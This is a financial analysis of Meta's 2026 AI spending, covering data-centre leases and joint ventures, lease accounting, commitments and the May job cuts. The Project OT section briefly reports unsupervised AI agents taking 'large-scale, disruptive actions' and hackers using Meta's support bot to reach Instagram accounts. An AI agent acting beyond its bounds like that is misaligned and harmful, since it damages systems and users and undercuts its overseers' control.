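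Some shareholders have sued instead, as Dina (2026) reported in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* two days after Meta launched the share sale. If they win, Meta could not sell shares to raise the $60 billion without diluting existing votes. It could still sell Class A shares or borrow, so the lawsuit threatens Zuckerberg's control more than it threatens the data centres.

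### Legal charges in the 2026 results

Meta's operating income, which is revenue minus total expenses, fell 37% from a year earlier to $13.0 billion in the third quarter. The drop was not all due to AI, because expenses included about $9.9 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young people on Meta's apps. Without the settlement, Gerut reported, operating income would have been $22.9 billion and earnings per share $7.40 instead of $3.83.

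The operating margin, or operating income as a share of revenue, halved from 40% to 20%. The settlement accounted for about three-quarters of that fall, but the margin would still have dropped to 35% without it because other costs were also growing faster than revenue. The second quarter had its own unusual charges, including the $2.4 billion for legal proceedings and $1.2 billion of severance pay.

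The settlement can't explain the negative free cash flow as easily. Meta recorded the charge all at once, which reduced profit, but it will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade. The amount depends partly on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. Spread evenly, $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, just over 1% of Meta's 2026 capital spending. Cash from operations was slightly higher in the third quarter than in either of the previous two, but capital spending used it up.

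The charges put one of Meta's forecasts at risk. In January, April and July, Meta predicted that its operating income in 2026 would exceed the $83.3 billion of 2025. It had earned $54.6 billion by the end of September, so it would need $28.6 billion in the fourth quarter, more than in any quarter of 2025 or 2026 so far.

On the day of the October results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal. If it lost and had to pay at once, the penalty would use up 30% of its cash and securities, and Meta would have to borrow more, sell more shares or build less.

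### The dispute over returns

Investors' main complaint is that Meta has not shown how the spending will pay for itself. Just before the October results, Otto noted that they still wanted clarity about returns to shareholders. Almazora reported that analysts at the investment bank William Blair expected investors to keep questioning the financing and the possibility of further share sales. Zuckerberg responded in the third-quarter results from Meta (2026) that "our investments are paying off" and the core business is strong.

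The advertising figures support Zuckerberg. Meta's revenue grew by 26% in the third quarter, a very high rate for a company with over $200 billion in annual sales. Meta would expect to sell more adverts at higher prices if better AI models kept people on its apps for longer and matched adverts to them more accurately. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, made the same argument to Newsday a year earlier, when revenue had also grown by 26%.

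But the same growth rate two years running also weakens the argument. Capital spending in the third quarter was 80% higher than a year earlier, yet revenue growth did not speed up. Within 2026 it slowed from 33% in the first quarter to 28% in the second and 26% in the third, although exchange rates raised the first figure. Meta might reply that growth would have slowed much more without the investment, and it could be right. Nobody outside the company can test that, because Meta doesn't report how much advertising revenue its AI systems add or how much of its computing they use. The systems that choose adverts may well be earning a good return while the much more expensive work on advanced models earns almost nothing.

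Meta's new AI products are at an early stage. Muse, a consumer AI agent that Meta launched in September, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in about six weeks. That was quick, but Meta could promote Muse to the 3.6 billion people who already used its apps daily, and an account doesn't necessarily bring in money. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, expected Meta's AI businesses to begin adding revenue in 2027. According to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, Zuckerberg said on the October results call that he planned to make Muse ten times more efficient in its use of computing within a year and hoped for high profits within several years. For now, any claim that Meta's AI spending is paying off can therefore only refer to advertising.

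Meta's depreciation was $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up by half from a year earlier, and most of the equipment it is buying this year has barely begun to depreciate. If two-thirds of $140 billion goes on servers that last five and a half years, those servers alone would add about $17 billion a year to Meta's expenses, nearly as much as its entire depreciation in 2025. Meta would also have to pay for their electricity and upkeep, and buy replacements in the early 2030s.

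Advertising could absorb that for a while, since Meta added $36.5 billion of revenue in 2025 and is on course to add over $50 billion in 2026. Advertising seems less likely to absorb several such years in a row, each larger than the last, unless Muse or another new business starts to earn significant money.

Investors seem divided. Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading when it reported the negative free cash flow, and five days later Meta had enough demand to enlarge its sale of Class A shares. Many shareholders evidently accept Zuckerberg's case, or at least think the shares are cheap enough to justify the risk.

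## How leased data centres are paid for and reported

Meta's capital spending forecast leaves out most of what it will pay for leased data centres. At the end of September 2026, it had signed leases committing it to $355.7 billion in future rent on data centres and other facilities it could not yet use. That was more than four times its long-term debt, and none of the rent was on its balance sheet. Jamnagar probably makes up about 1% of the total.

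### Four ways to get computing capacity

Meta owns some data centres, rents others, buys computing capacity from cloud companies and shares ownership of a few sites with investors. The same computers can add a lot to its capital spending or nothing, depending on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Who bears the main risks | What Meta counts as capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site that Meta owns | Meta | Meta | Land, buildings and servers |
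| Leased building with Meta's own servers | Landlord for the building, Meta for the servers | Landlord for construction, Meta for weak demand during the lease | Servers, plus part of the rent under a finance lease |
| Computing rented from a cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company for ageing equipment, Meta for weak demand during the contract | Usually nothing |
| Joint venture with investors | Investors and their lenders for most of the buildings, Meta for the servers | Investors, with a large guarantee from Meta | Servers, plus whatever Meta spent on the site before the venture took it over |

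Meta is building a one-gigawatt campus of its own in Lebanon, Indiana, for more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026). Meta broke ground in February 2026 and expects to open the site in late 2027 or early 2028. Payments to builders count as capital spending when Meta makes them, so nearly two years of spending will appear in its accounts before the site opens. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $61.0 billion in unfinished data centres, networks and servers, up from $50.5 billion three months earlier. If a site costs too much or Meta does not need it, Meta bears the whole loss.

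At Jamnagar, Reliance pays for the halls and the power equipment, and Meta will apparently fill them with its own servers. Reliance also pays for any construction overruns, unless the contract passes them on. Once the halls are ready, Meta owes the rent whether or not it needs the space. Long leases carry another risk, according to btw.media, an online publication that analysed Meta's June accounts, because halls designed for one generation of chips may need costly changes for the next.

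When Meta rents ready-to-use computing capacity, a cloud company buys the chips, houses them and charges Meta for their use. Meta records the fees as running costs. The cloud company may be left with outdated chips when the contract ends, and presumably charges for that risk. Meta can't cancel most of these contracts, so it may have to pay for machines it doesn't use. Under one more flexible agreement, Meta may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but less if the provider finds other customers, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to Meta's March accounts.

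Meta may also be able to resell computing it doesn't need. Zuckerberg told investors on the July results call that the company was getting many offers for its computing "at a significant premium over what we paid for it" (Meta, 2026). Being able to resell makes a long lease less risky while computing is scarce, but it would help much less in a slump, when other companies would also be trying to sell spare capacity.

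### The joint ventures in Louisiana and Texas

Meta began Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana, by itself and moved it into a joint venture in October 2025. Funds managed by the American investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% and Meta owns 20%. In its quarterly report for March 2026, Meta put the development cost at about $27 billion. The owners share this in proportion to their stakes, so Meta's part is $5.4 billion. Meta will rent the buildings from 2029 on four-year leases, which it can renew for up to 20 years in total. The rent for the first four years is $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

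Few investors would put up $21.6 billion for buildings whose only tenant, Meta, could leave after four years. Meta has therefore given the venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the buildings are worth less than a set amount when it leaves. That amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If it had fallen to $24 billion when Meta left and the buildings were worth $15 billion, Meta could owe up to $9 billion.

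Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee because it judged that it would probably never have to pay. It did disclose a maximum possible loss of $45.99 billion, which includes its existing stake, the initial rent, the contributions it still has to make and the full guarantee.

Meta also kept the venture's assets and debts off its own balance sheet. US accounting rules require a company to include such a venture in its accounts if it controls the decisions that matter most to the venture's finances and stands to gain or lose substantially from them. Meta will manage the construction and the property, but it argued that the most important decisions are about finding new tenants or buyers for the buildings, and that it does not control those. This argument is reasonable if Meta might leave the campus after four years, but weaker if it stays for 20, because nobody would then need to find a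 new tenant and the way the campus was built and run would matter more. Meta acknowledged that its conclusion required "significant judgment".

In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with the investment manager BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $14 billion, of which BlackRock's share is $11.2 billion and Meta's is $2.8 billion. Meta will rent the whole campus, again for four years with options to stay for 20. It has also guaranteed up to about $13 billion of the buildings' value for the first 16 years.

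Meta had already started building at El Paso. It agreed to contribute the land and unfinished buildings, worth about $2.3 billion, while BlackRock would put in about $4.9 billion in cash. Meta would then take out about $1 billion, leaving it with $1.3 billion in a $6.2 billion venture, close to its agreed 20% share. Meta thus got back part of what it had spent and will pay a fifth of the remaining construction cost.

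Most of BlackRock's contribution will probably come from lenders, because the deal includes $12.5 billion of debt, more than BlackRock's entire share of the construction cost. The extra may cover interest until Meta starts paying rent, since the first capacity isn't due until 2028.

Meta also described El Paso as an investment of over $10 billion "from Meta", which looks inconsistent with a $2.8 billion share. The likely explanation is that the $14 billion excludes servers, which Meta will have to buy itself and count as capital spending.

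Together the investors in Louisiana and Texas are covering $32.8 billion of construction that Meta would otherwise have paid for over several years. In return, Meta pays rent and provides the guarantees. Meta's own cash contributions also normally fall outside its capex figure, because they buy a stake in another company rather than property. Neither Meta nor Reliance has mentioned joint ownership or a guarantee at Jamnagar, so Reliance presumably bears the risk that the buildings will be worth little when Meta leaves.

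### An estimate of Jamnagar's rent

Landlords usually price large data centres by the kilowatt of capacity per month. The companies did not disclose the price or length of the lease. Assuming $100 per kilowatt per month and a 15-year term, 168 MW would cost Meta about $202 million a year, or $3.0 billion in total.

The American ventures provide a rough check on the price. Hyperion's annual rent is about 11.4% of its development cost. If Reliance charged the same percentage and built at El Paso's cost of $14 million per megawatt, the rent would be about $133 per kilowatt per month. Construction is generally cheaper in India, and at half the El Paso cost the rent would be about $67. The $100 assumption is in the middle of this range, and the range corresponds to a total of $2.0-4.0 billion over 15 years.

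Reliance might charge a higher percentage than the Hyperion venture because it has no known guarantee from Meta and provides day-to-day services. It might instead charge a lower percentage to attract a famous first tenant to its campus.

Meta has agreed to pay for energy on top of the rent. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 168 MW all year would cost about $118 million. If AI servers cost $30 million per megawatt, another rough assumption, filling the site with them would cost Meta about $5 billion, more than 15 years of rent. Servers for running Instagram and WhatsApp could be much cheaper.

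### From signature to payment

When Meta signs a lease on an unfinished building, it adds the promised rent to its total for leases not yet commenced, which it publishes in the notes to its accounts. It normally records no asset or debt at signing. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), on the financial website Second Order, explains that a lease commences when the landlord makes the property available. For a data centre, that generally means a finished hall with power and working cooling.

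As an exception, tenants who control a building during construction must record it as their own while it is being built. They might have control because they own the land, for example, or could take over the half-built structure. This probably doesn't apply to Meta at Jamnagar, because Reliance is building on land inside its own refinery complex, although the contract could give Meta unusual rights.

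When a lease commences, Meta records a debt to the landlord, called a lease liability, and an asset of similar size for its right to use the building. The liability is smaller than the total rent because Meta discounts later payments to reflect the interest that money could earn in the meantime. Meta's average discount rate for operating leases was 4.3% at the end of 2025. At that rate, 15 annual payments of $202 million, which total $3.0 billion, are worth about $2.2 billion on the first day.

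Both totals would exclude most of the energy bill, because payments that vary with use are not fixed rent. Meta would record those payments as it used the power.

Once the lease commences, Meta's accounting for it depends on the class of lease. Under an operating lease, Meta would record the same operating expense of $202 million each year. The rent payments would reduce its operating cash flow, and therefore its free cash flow, but would not count as capital spending.

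Under a finance lease, Meta would treat the same payments as loan repayments. In the first year, about $94 million would be interest and $107 million would be principal. Only the principal counts towards Meta's capex figure, so that figure would include just over half of the first year's rent. The proportion would rise each year as Meta paid off the debt, reaching 96% in the last year. The total expense would be higher in the early years, starting at about $241 million, because Meta would record interest on top of an equal yearly share of the asset's cost.

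In both cases, Meta's own servers still count as capital spending, though Meta may pay for them after delivery. At the end of March 2026, Meta owed suppliers $16.0 billion for property and equipment it had received or recorded.

Meta and Reliance have not disclosed the class of the Jamnagar lease. Under US rules, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of these conditions:

- The tenant gets ownership at the end.
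- The tenant is reasonably certain to use an option to buy.
- The lease lasts for most of the asset's remaining life, which accountants often take to mean 75%.
- The discounted rent, plus any value the tenant guarantees, comes to nearly all of the asset's value, often taken to mean 90%.
- The asset is so specialised that the landlord would have no other use for it.

Neither company has mentioned a sale to Meta, and 15 years is well short of most of a new building's life. Reliance is designing the halls for Meta, but another hyperscaler could probably adapt them. The value condition is harder to judge. At El Paso's construction cost per megawatt, 168 MW would be worth about $2.35 billion, and the discounted rent of $2.2 billion would be 93% of that. At a discount rate of 5.5%, the rent would be 86% of the value. Small changes in the rent, the length of the lease or the value of the site could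 change how the lease is classified.

Judging by Meta's other leases, Jamnagar is more likely to be an operating lease than a finance lease. At the end of 2025, Meta had $25.2 billion of operating lease liabilities and $1.2 billion of finance lease liabilities. If Jamnagar is an operating lease, Meta's capex figure will not include its rent.

### How much of Jamnagar belongs to 2026

Meta's capital spending in 2026 can include almost none of the cost of Jamnagar, because Meta should owe no ordinary rent until Reliance delivers the site in about mid-2028. Meta also has little reason to buy servers two years early, because they would lose value in storage as newer chips came out.

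Meta could have paid a deposit on equipment or some of the rent in advance. It seems to have prepaid rent elsewhere, since in March 2026 its assets under finance leases had cost $8.8 billion, several times what it still owed on such leases three months earlier. But even if Meta paid a full year of Jamnagar's rent ($202 million) in 2026 and counted all of it as capital spending, that would be about 0.14% of the $140 billion midpoint of its forecast. The servers could visibly affect the figures for 2027 and 2028.

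### The growth of leases not yet commenced

In September 2025, Meta had $58.14 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to the financial data site opencapital.sh. A year later it had about six times as much. The table shows the total at the end of each quarter, in billions of dollars.

| End of quarter | Leases not yet commenced | Change in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 58.1 | +5.6 |
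| December 2025 | 103.8 | +45.6 |
| March 2026 | 182.9 | +79.1 |
| June 2026 | 279.0 | +96.1 |
| September 2026 | 355.7 | +76.7 |

Meta signed about $68 billion of additional data centre leases in July 2026. They run for 18 to 20 years and should start in 2027 and 2028. btw.media warned against adding them to the June total, because other leases could start or change. The September total was only about $9 billion higher than that sum, which suggests that Meta slowed its leasing after July. However, Meta may have signed more than $9 billion in new leases during that time, because leases that commence drop out of the total.

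The estimated $3.0 billion for Jamnagar is 1.1% of the June total and 0.9% of the September total. Meta doesn't list its leases by site, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the June total includes Jamnagar. The total should include it if the companies had signed the lease by 10 June, when they announced it.

Other companies are signing similar leases. The largest cloud companies had more than $700 billion of them in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). By November, Sean counted about $1.3 trillion across Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. Meta's share was 27%, more than Alphabet's and Amazon's combined, although both of those companies have big cloud businesses whose customers help pay for their data centres.

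### Other contractual commitments

Meta reports a separate figure for non-cancelable contractual commitments, which excludes leases that have not yet commenced. These commitments are mostly for cloud computing, servers, network equipment, energy for data centres and hardware for its Reality Labs division. They rose from $237.67 billion in March 2026 to $349.31 billion in June. By September they had reached $454.52 billion, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026).

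News reports have put Meta's future spending at $825 billion, which combines these categories. InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's coverage, listed $355.7 billion of leases, $454.5 billion of other contracts and up to $14.7 billion of possible cloud purchases. The total therefore includes cloud purchases that Meta may never have to make in full, and it mixes rent for the 2040s with servers due within weeks.

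The other contracts fall due much sooner than most of the leases. According to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), Meta's September filing shows $45.85 billion due in the last three months of 2026, $121.41 billion in 2027 and $287.26 billion after that. The 2027 figure is about $74 billion higher than the $47.65 billion Meta expected in March. Some of this will be capital spending on servers, and some will be cloud fees, which are running costs.

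Some suppliers also want security before they deliver. By March 2026 Meta had set aside $5 billion under a multi-year purchase agreement, and it can't use the money for anything else until it has met its obligations.

Meta's commitments leave out clean energy contracts that set no fixed or minimum volume, because Meta can't know in advance what it will pay. Its wind and solar contracts in India may be among them. Comparisons with other companies are also unreliable. Alphabet reported $802.1 billion of commitments lasting more than a year, but when prices or volumes can change, it counts the maximum it could owe, while Meta counts the minimum.

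### Whether the leases are hidden debt

Critics of the industry's finances often call such leases hidden debt because Meta has promised to pay for decades, generally can't cancel, and doesn't record the commitment on its balance sheet until the building is ready. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* raised the question of how much future capacity Meta is financing through long commitments that don't show up in its current capital spending. For a lender deciding whether Meta can repay a bond in 2035, the rent due that year matters about as much as the interest on Meta's other bonds.

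btw.media disagreed with calling the leases debt. Meta has not borrowed the money, and the total is a simple sum of future rents with no discount for time. Meta also gets something different from a borrower. It receives the use of a building, and if the landlord never delivers the building, Meta normally owes no rent. Someone who has borrowed money to build a data centre has to repay the loan even if construction fails.

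The total is smaller when future rent is discounted to its present value. At the end of 2025, the discounted value of Meta's operating leases was 75% of the rent it still had to pay. The percentage is lower for longer leases that start later. At a 5% discount rate, a 19-year lease that begins in a year and a half would be worth about 59% of its total rent today. If the leases that have not yet commenced are worth between 60% and 75% of their total rent, their discounted value is roughly $210-270 billion, still around three times Meta's long-term debt of $80.9 billion.

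"Debt" is therefore a more accurate criticism than "hidden", since most of the rent will become lease liabilities as landlords hand over the buildings, and Meta publishes the total every quarter. But Meta's disclosure could be much better. Amazon divides its total by the year in which payments are due, while Meta gives only ranges for the leases' starting dates, from late 2026 to 2036, and their lengths, up to 30 years. Investors can't tell from this how much rent Meta will owe in 2029, or how many megawatts it will get for the money.

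The criticism applies most strongly to the joint ventures, where lenders have advanced money for construction, probably largely because of Meta's leases and guarantees. Meta reports the most it could lose at Hyperion, but the debt is not on its balance sheet.

Meta's shares fell when the September figures came out. They had risen in after-hours trading on its results, but dropped by as much as 7.1% the next day, according to *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. The cost of insuring Meta's bonds against default for five years rose to a record 119.3 basis points, or about $119,300 a year for every $10 million of debt. The commitments were probably not the only cause, because investors also learned that week of the negative free cash flow, the new class of shares and the $25 billion penalty. That price still implies that investors consider a default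 unlikely.

The Bank of England has also expressed concern that borrowing for AI could add to risks in the wider financial system. Trouble could spread through the El Paso deal because lenders depend on the venture, which depends on rent from Meta, which in turn depends on advertising and on investors who keep buying its shares and bonds. If Meta left after four years because demand for computing had collapsed, the buildings would probably lose value just as Meta's guarantee came due. The Jamnagar arrangement is simpler, as far as the companies have described it. Reliance has large profits from other businesses and could absorb the loss of a tenant paying around $200 million a year, though it would be left with halls designed for Meta.

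## The 8,000 job cuts and their connection to the spending

Wages are one of the few large costs that Meta can reduce quickly, because it can't cancel most of its leases and supply contracts. On 20 May 2026 it cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, partly to offset what it called its "other investments". The cuts probably save about $3 billion a year, a little over 2% of Meta's capital spending for 2026, but severance pay will use up most of the 2026 savings.

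### From the April memo to the May cuts

Employees had about four weeks' warning of the layoffs. On 23 April Bloomberg published a memo by Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, and Meta confirmed the report. According to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), Gale wrote that the layoffs would take place on 20 May and that Meta would also leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. She wrote that the cuts were meant to improve efficiency and help "offset the other investments we're making". People Matters reported that she would normally have settled more details first, but the plan had leaked.

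Gale did not specify the investments. Fortune (2026) took the phrase as a reference to AI spending, which is the natural reading. About a week later, Meta raised its capital spending forecast for the year by $10 billion. Meta gave the same reason for the cuts in its email to the people who lost their jobs, according to VCPost (2026).

On 18 May Gale announced in a memo that another 7,000 employees would move to AI work. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) describes new groups working on AI products, including agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The Star's *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) adds that Meta planned to eliminate managerial roles. Gale wrote that many departments could now work with "a flatter structure" and smaller teams.

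Meta told staff to work from home on the day of the cuts and sent the layoff emails early in the morning, local time. VCPost reported severance of 16 weeks' base pay plus two weeks for each year of service.

Reports about the overhaul use a figure of 20% in two ways. Sinkewicz (2026) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* that the overhaul would affect about 20% of employees. The 8,000 who lost their jobs and the 7,000 who moved make up 19% of the workforce, so the 20% probably includes both groups. People Matters relayed reports that Meta might eventually lay off up to 20% of employees in several rounds, which it has not done.

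### Who lost their jobs

US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff and to tell state authorities which positions will be cut. Meta's notices covered 4,665 positions, or 58% of the roughly 8,000 job cuts. Most of the other roughly 3,300 were presumably in other countries, though US notices don't always include every small office.

More than 1,400 of the 4,665 positions (30%) were managers' jobs. If about one in seven Meta employees was a manager, which would be fairly typical, managers were about two and a half times as likely as other staff to lose their jobs. But a "product manager" at a technology company often supervises nobody, so the number of supervisors who left may be lower than 1,400.

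The cuts hit engineering and product teams hardest, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. TechSpot reported that some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30% by the end of May, but that figure includes people who moved to other parts of Meta.

Twenty-six employees have sued Meta, alleging that its AI systems targeted workers on medical leave for the layoffs. Meta has said that people, not AI, decide performance ratings and promotions. That statement does not directly address how it chose whom to lay off.

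### Headcount before and after

Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025 and just under 78,000 at the end of March 2026. It reported 75,472 for the end of June, 1% fewer than a year earlier. That figure still included about 8,000 people affected by the May cuts, many of whom were probably serving out their notice. Meta expected most of them to drop out of the count by the end of September.

Without them, Meta would have had about 67,500 employees in June, 14% fewer than at the end of 2025 and a larger drop than the announced 10%. About 2,500 of the reduction since March came from people leaving for other reasons faster than Meta replaced them, which fits its decision to leave 6,000 roles unfilled.

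### What the cuts save

Meta doesn't publish the average cost of an employee. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost $400,000 a year in salary, shares, benefits and payroll taxes, the cuts would save $3.2 billion a year. Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance in the second quarter, or about $147,500 a person. The table shows how the savings change with the assumed cost per job. It uses $140 billion, the middle of Meta's forecast, for capital spending in 2026.

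| Assumed yearly cost per job | Yearly saving | Share of 2026 capital spending | Time to recover severance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.7% | 5.9 months |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.3% | 4.4 months |
| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 2.9% | 3.5 months |

Meta's accounts provide a rough check on the $400,000 figure. In the first half of 2025, the company recorded $8.98 billion of share-based pay for about 76,000 employees. Annualised, that is $236,000 per employee before salary, so the average employee probably cost more than $400,000 a year. The people who left may have cost less than average, especially those outside the United States.

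The cash saving is smaller, because Meta pays its employees partly in shares. Share-based pay counts as an expense, but ending it frees little cash for servers. If half of the $400,000 was in shares, the cuts would free about $1.6 billion of cash a year, plus some of the tax Meta pays when share awards vest.

Hardly any of the savings from the job cuts come in 2026. With 60 days' notice, US staff would have stayed on the payroll until about 19 July. If everyone being cut left then, Meta would save roughly $1.5 billion by the end of December, or $0.3 billion after severance. Meta spent an average of more than $0.3 billion a day on capital projects in the third quarter.

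The saving matters more in later years because it recurs, while each server is bought only once. The $3.2 billion is about the same as a year's rent on Hyperion, the Louisiana campus that Meta shares with Blue Owl's funds. It is also nearly a fifth of the roughly $17 billion a year that depreciation on servers bought in 2026 might add to Meta's expenses. Gale's word "offset" is therefore reasonable if she meant the effect on Meta's profits, although the cuts provide little of the cash needed to buy the equipment.

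### Why Meta's expenses kept rising

Meta has been spending more on its remaining and newly hired staff. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, named employee compensation first among the causes of higher expenses. She attributed the growth in pay, apart from severance, to technical hires over the past year, "particularly AI talent". Share-based pay was $7.66 billion in the second quarter, $2.8 billion more than a year earlier. That quarterly increase is nearly as large as the estimated full-year saving from cutting 8,000 jobs.

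TechSpot reported that Meta had intended to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers. The "other investments" in Gale's memo thus seem to have included pay for engineers as well as data centres. Meta also intends to use its new non-voting shares to help pay employees, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

Li also named the fees Meta pays other companies to use their AI models as a rising cost, but did not give an amount. If Meta's engineers use those models to do work that colleagues used to do, part of the saving in wages goes to those companies.

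Meta's forecast of its total expenses did not fall after the cuts, and the top of the range was still $169 billion in July. The cuts may nonetheless have helped to limit expenses, since Meta absorbed $3.6 billion of legal charges and severance in the second quarter without raising the top of the range.

In the third quarter, Meta reported costs of $51.6 billion, or $41.7 billion without the settlement with state attorneys general. The lower figure was $3.3 billion more than second-quarter costs without that quarter's legal charges and severance. Research and development costs, which include most engineers' pay, fell from $21.7 billion to $20.1 billion, according to Who Reports Today's *META earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). A smaller payroll and the end of the severance charges could explain the drop. But the cost of revenue, which includes running the data centres, rose by $2.0 billion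 over the same period.

### Project OT and the plan to replace work with AI

Meta had been planning since January to redesign its teams around AI, which suggests that the job cuts were not only meant to save money. In *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, a Reuters investigation, Paul (2026) described Project OT, short for "Organisation Transformation", which Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised at a retreat in Hawaii. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise it. Executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, through layoffs, closing open positions and pushing out people whom Meta rated as poor performers. They planned one round of cuts for May and another for November.

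The evidence for the plan is strong. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026), Paul drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and on interviews with more than 20 people. Meta confirmed the two rounds and the 60% figure, but said the figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams and that it had never intended to cut 60% of the whole company.

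One human-resources executive projected cuts at least as large as those of three years earlier, which removed about 25% of Meta's staff. A quarter of the March workforce would be about 19,500 people, so on that projection 11,500 or more might have lost their jobs after the first 8,000. Meta said that it cancelled the second round before deciding how many jobs to cut.

Replacing staff with AI was therefore a real aim, but AI was probably not yet doing the work of most of the 8,000 when they left. The idea had some basis in a small trial in 2025, when a product executive, Ime Archibong, set up five teams, each with two or three engineers and a designer. They used AI tools to build prototypes in four weeks instead of following six-month plans. Such teams may work well on new products, but that would not show that thousands of people elsewhere are unnecessary.

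The results across the company were mixed. In June the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while new or upgraded features that reached users had risen 36%. The Next Web concluded that the agents were producing "volume rather than value". That seems too harsh, because a 36% increase from a workforce that had not grown would normally be excellent. But a new button and a new app each count as one feature, and AI may have helped most with small features.

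The extra code also caused trouble. According to internal posts, major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year, and the time employees spent dealing with them rose 70%. In April one employee warned that unsupervised agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Two months later, hackers used Meta's AI customer support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts. Meta declined to comment on the internal figures.

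In July, Zuckerberg acknowledged to employees that agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over the previous four months, though he still expected benefits within three to six months. On the results call that month, he told investors that AI was helping Meta's teams develop products faster. Both statements can be true, because AI can speed up engineers without being able to replace them.

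The work Meta gave some of the 7,000 transferred employees also suggests that it was preparing for agents it did not yet have. It assigned engineers to write software problems as training data for AI models, which many of them considered rote work. It also required US employees to have software on their devices that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements, so that agents could learn to use computers as people do. Employees became convinced that they were training their replacements. Meta told Reuters that data from the engineering group had helped train a model it released in July.

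### Fewer layers of management

Gale's May memo and the large share of managers in the US notices support a third explanation, that Meta wanted fewer managers. An internal guide, the "AI-Native Playbook", set out how this would work. Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become "pods" of three to five, and engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder". The heads of larger units would oversee 30 to 50 people each. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

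A department of 400 people needs 50 first-line managers if each manages eight employees, but only 8 to 13 if each manages 30 to 50. Somebody still has to organise the daily work, and at Meta that fell to pod leads without formal authority. One of them complained of getting neither manager training nor access to the tools for rating staff. Some of the saving in managers' pay therefore comes from giving their duties to other people.

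Removing managers can explain only a minority of the cuts, since about 70% of the positions in the US notices were not management jobs. Removing managers also depended partly on AI, because Meta expected "agent-assisted analysis" to help set each team's priorities. The three explanations are parts of one plan. Meta described Project OT to Reuters as an effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priorities such as producing training data.

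### The cancelled second round

On the night of 19 May, hours before the layoffs, Zuckerberg stopped planning for the November round. If the May cuts had depended on agents taking over the work immediately, doubts about agents would have been a reason to stop them too. Since he went ahead, lower costs and flatter teams were probably reason enough for the first round. It may also have been too late to cancel that round, which Meta had announced four weeks earlier.

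Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. TechSpot connects the decision to employees' resistance and technical problems. By then, infrastructure teams had been warning about reliability since March, and staff were in open revolt. But Bosworth's post comparing code and features dates from June, so it cannot have prompted a decision in May.

Soon after the cuts, Zuckerberg told staff he did not expect other company-wide layoffs in 2026. He repeated this in June, when he admitted Meta had made mistakes in the overhaul and would "almost certainly make more", according to Prokerala's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). He also wrote that he didn't want to "over promise" because the world was changing in ways outside Meta's control, though many reports called his statement a promise. It does not rule out cuts in single teams, dismissals for poor performance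 or another large round in 2027.

Meta also reversed some of the changes that had angered employees. It paused the tracking programme in June and let some people in the AI engineering group return to their old teams. Morale had already suffered. The share of employees with a favourable view of the company fell from 74% to 55% in Meta's half-year survey. In September, Klaric (2026) described a culture that had turned "mercenary" in the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*.

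Zuckerberg appears to have kept his word so far. There were no reports of another company-wide round of cuts by early December, though Meta's October decision to move investment away from Reality Labs could lead to job losses there. He still supports the idea behind Project OT. In a summer essay, he predicted plenty of jobs across the economy but wrote that "company sizes may shrink". If agents improve as he expected in July, Meta will have to decide in 2027 whether to return to the plan it dropped.

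### Whether the cuts have anything to do with India

Neither Meta nor Reliance has connected the layoffs to the lease. On the results call in July, seven weeks after the companies announced the data centre, Meta's executives did not mention Reliance or Jamnagar. India came up only in remarks about Kunal Shah, the new head of WhatsApp, who had built a payments company there, and about an Indian clothing brand that had increased its sales with Meta's advertising tools.

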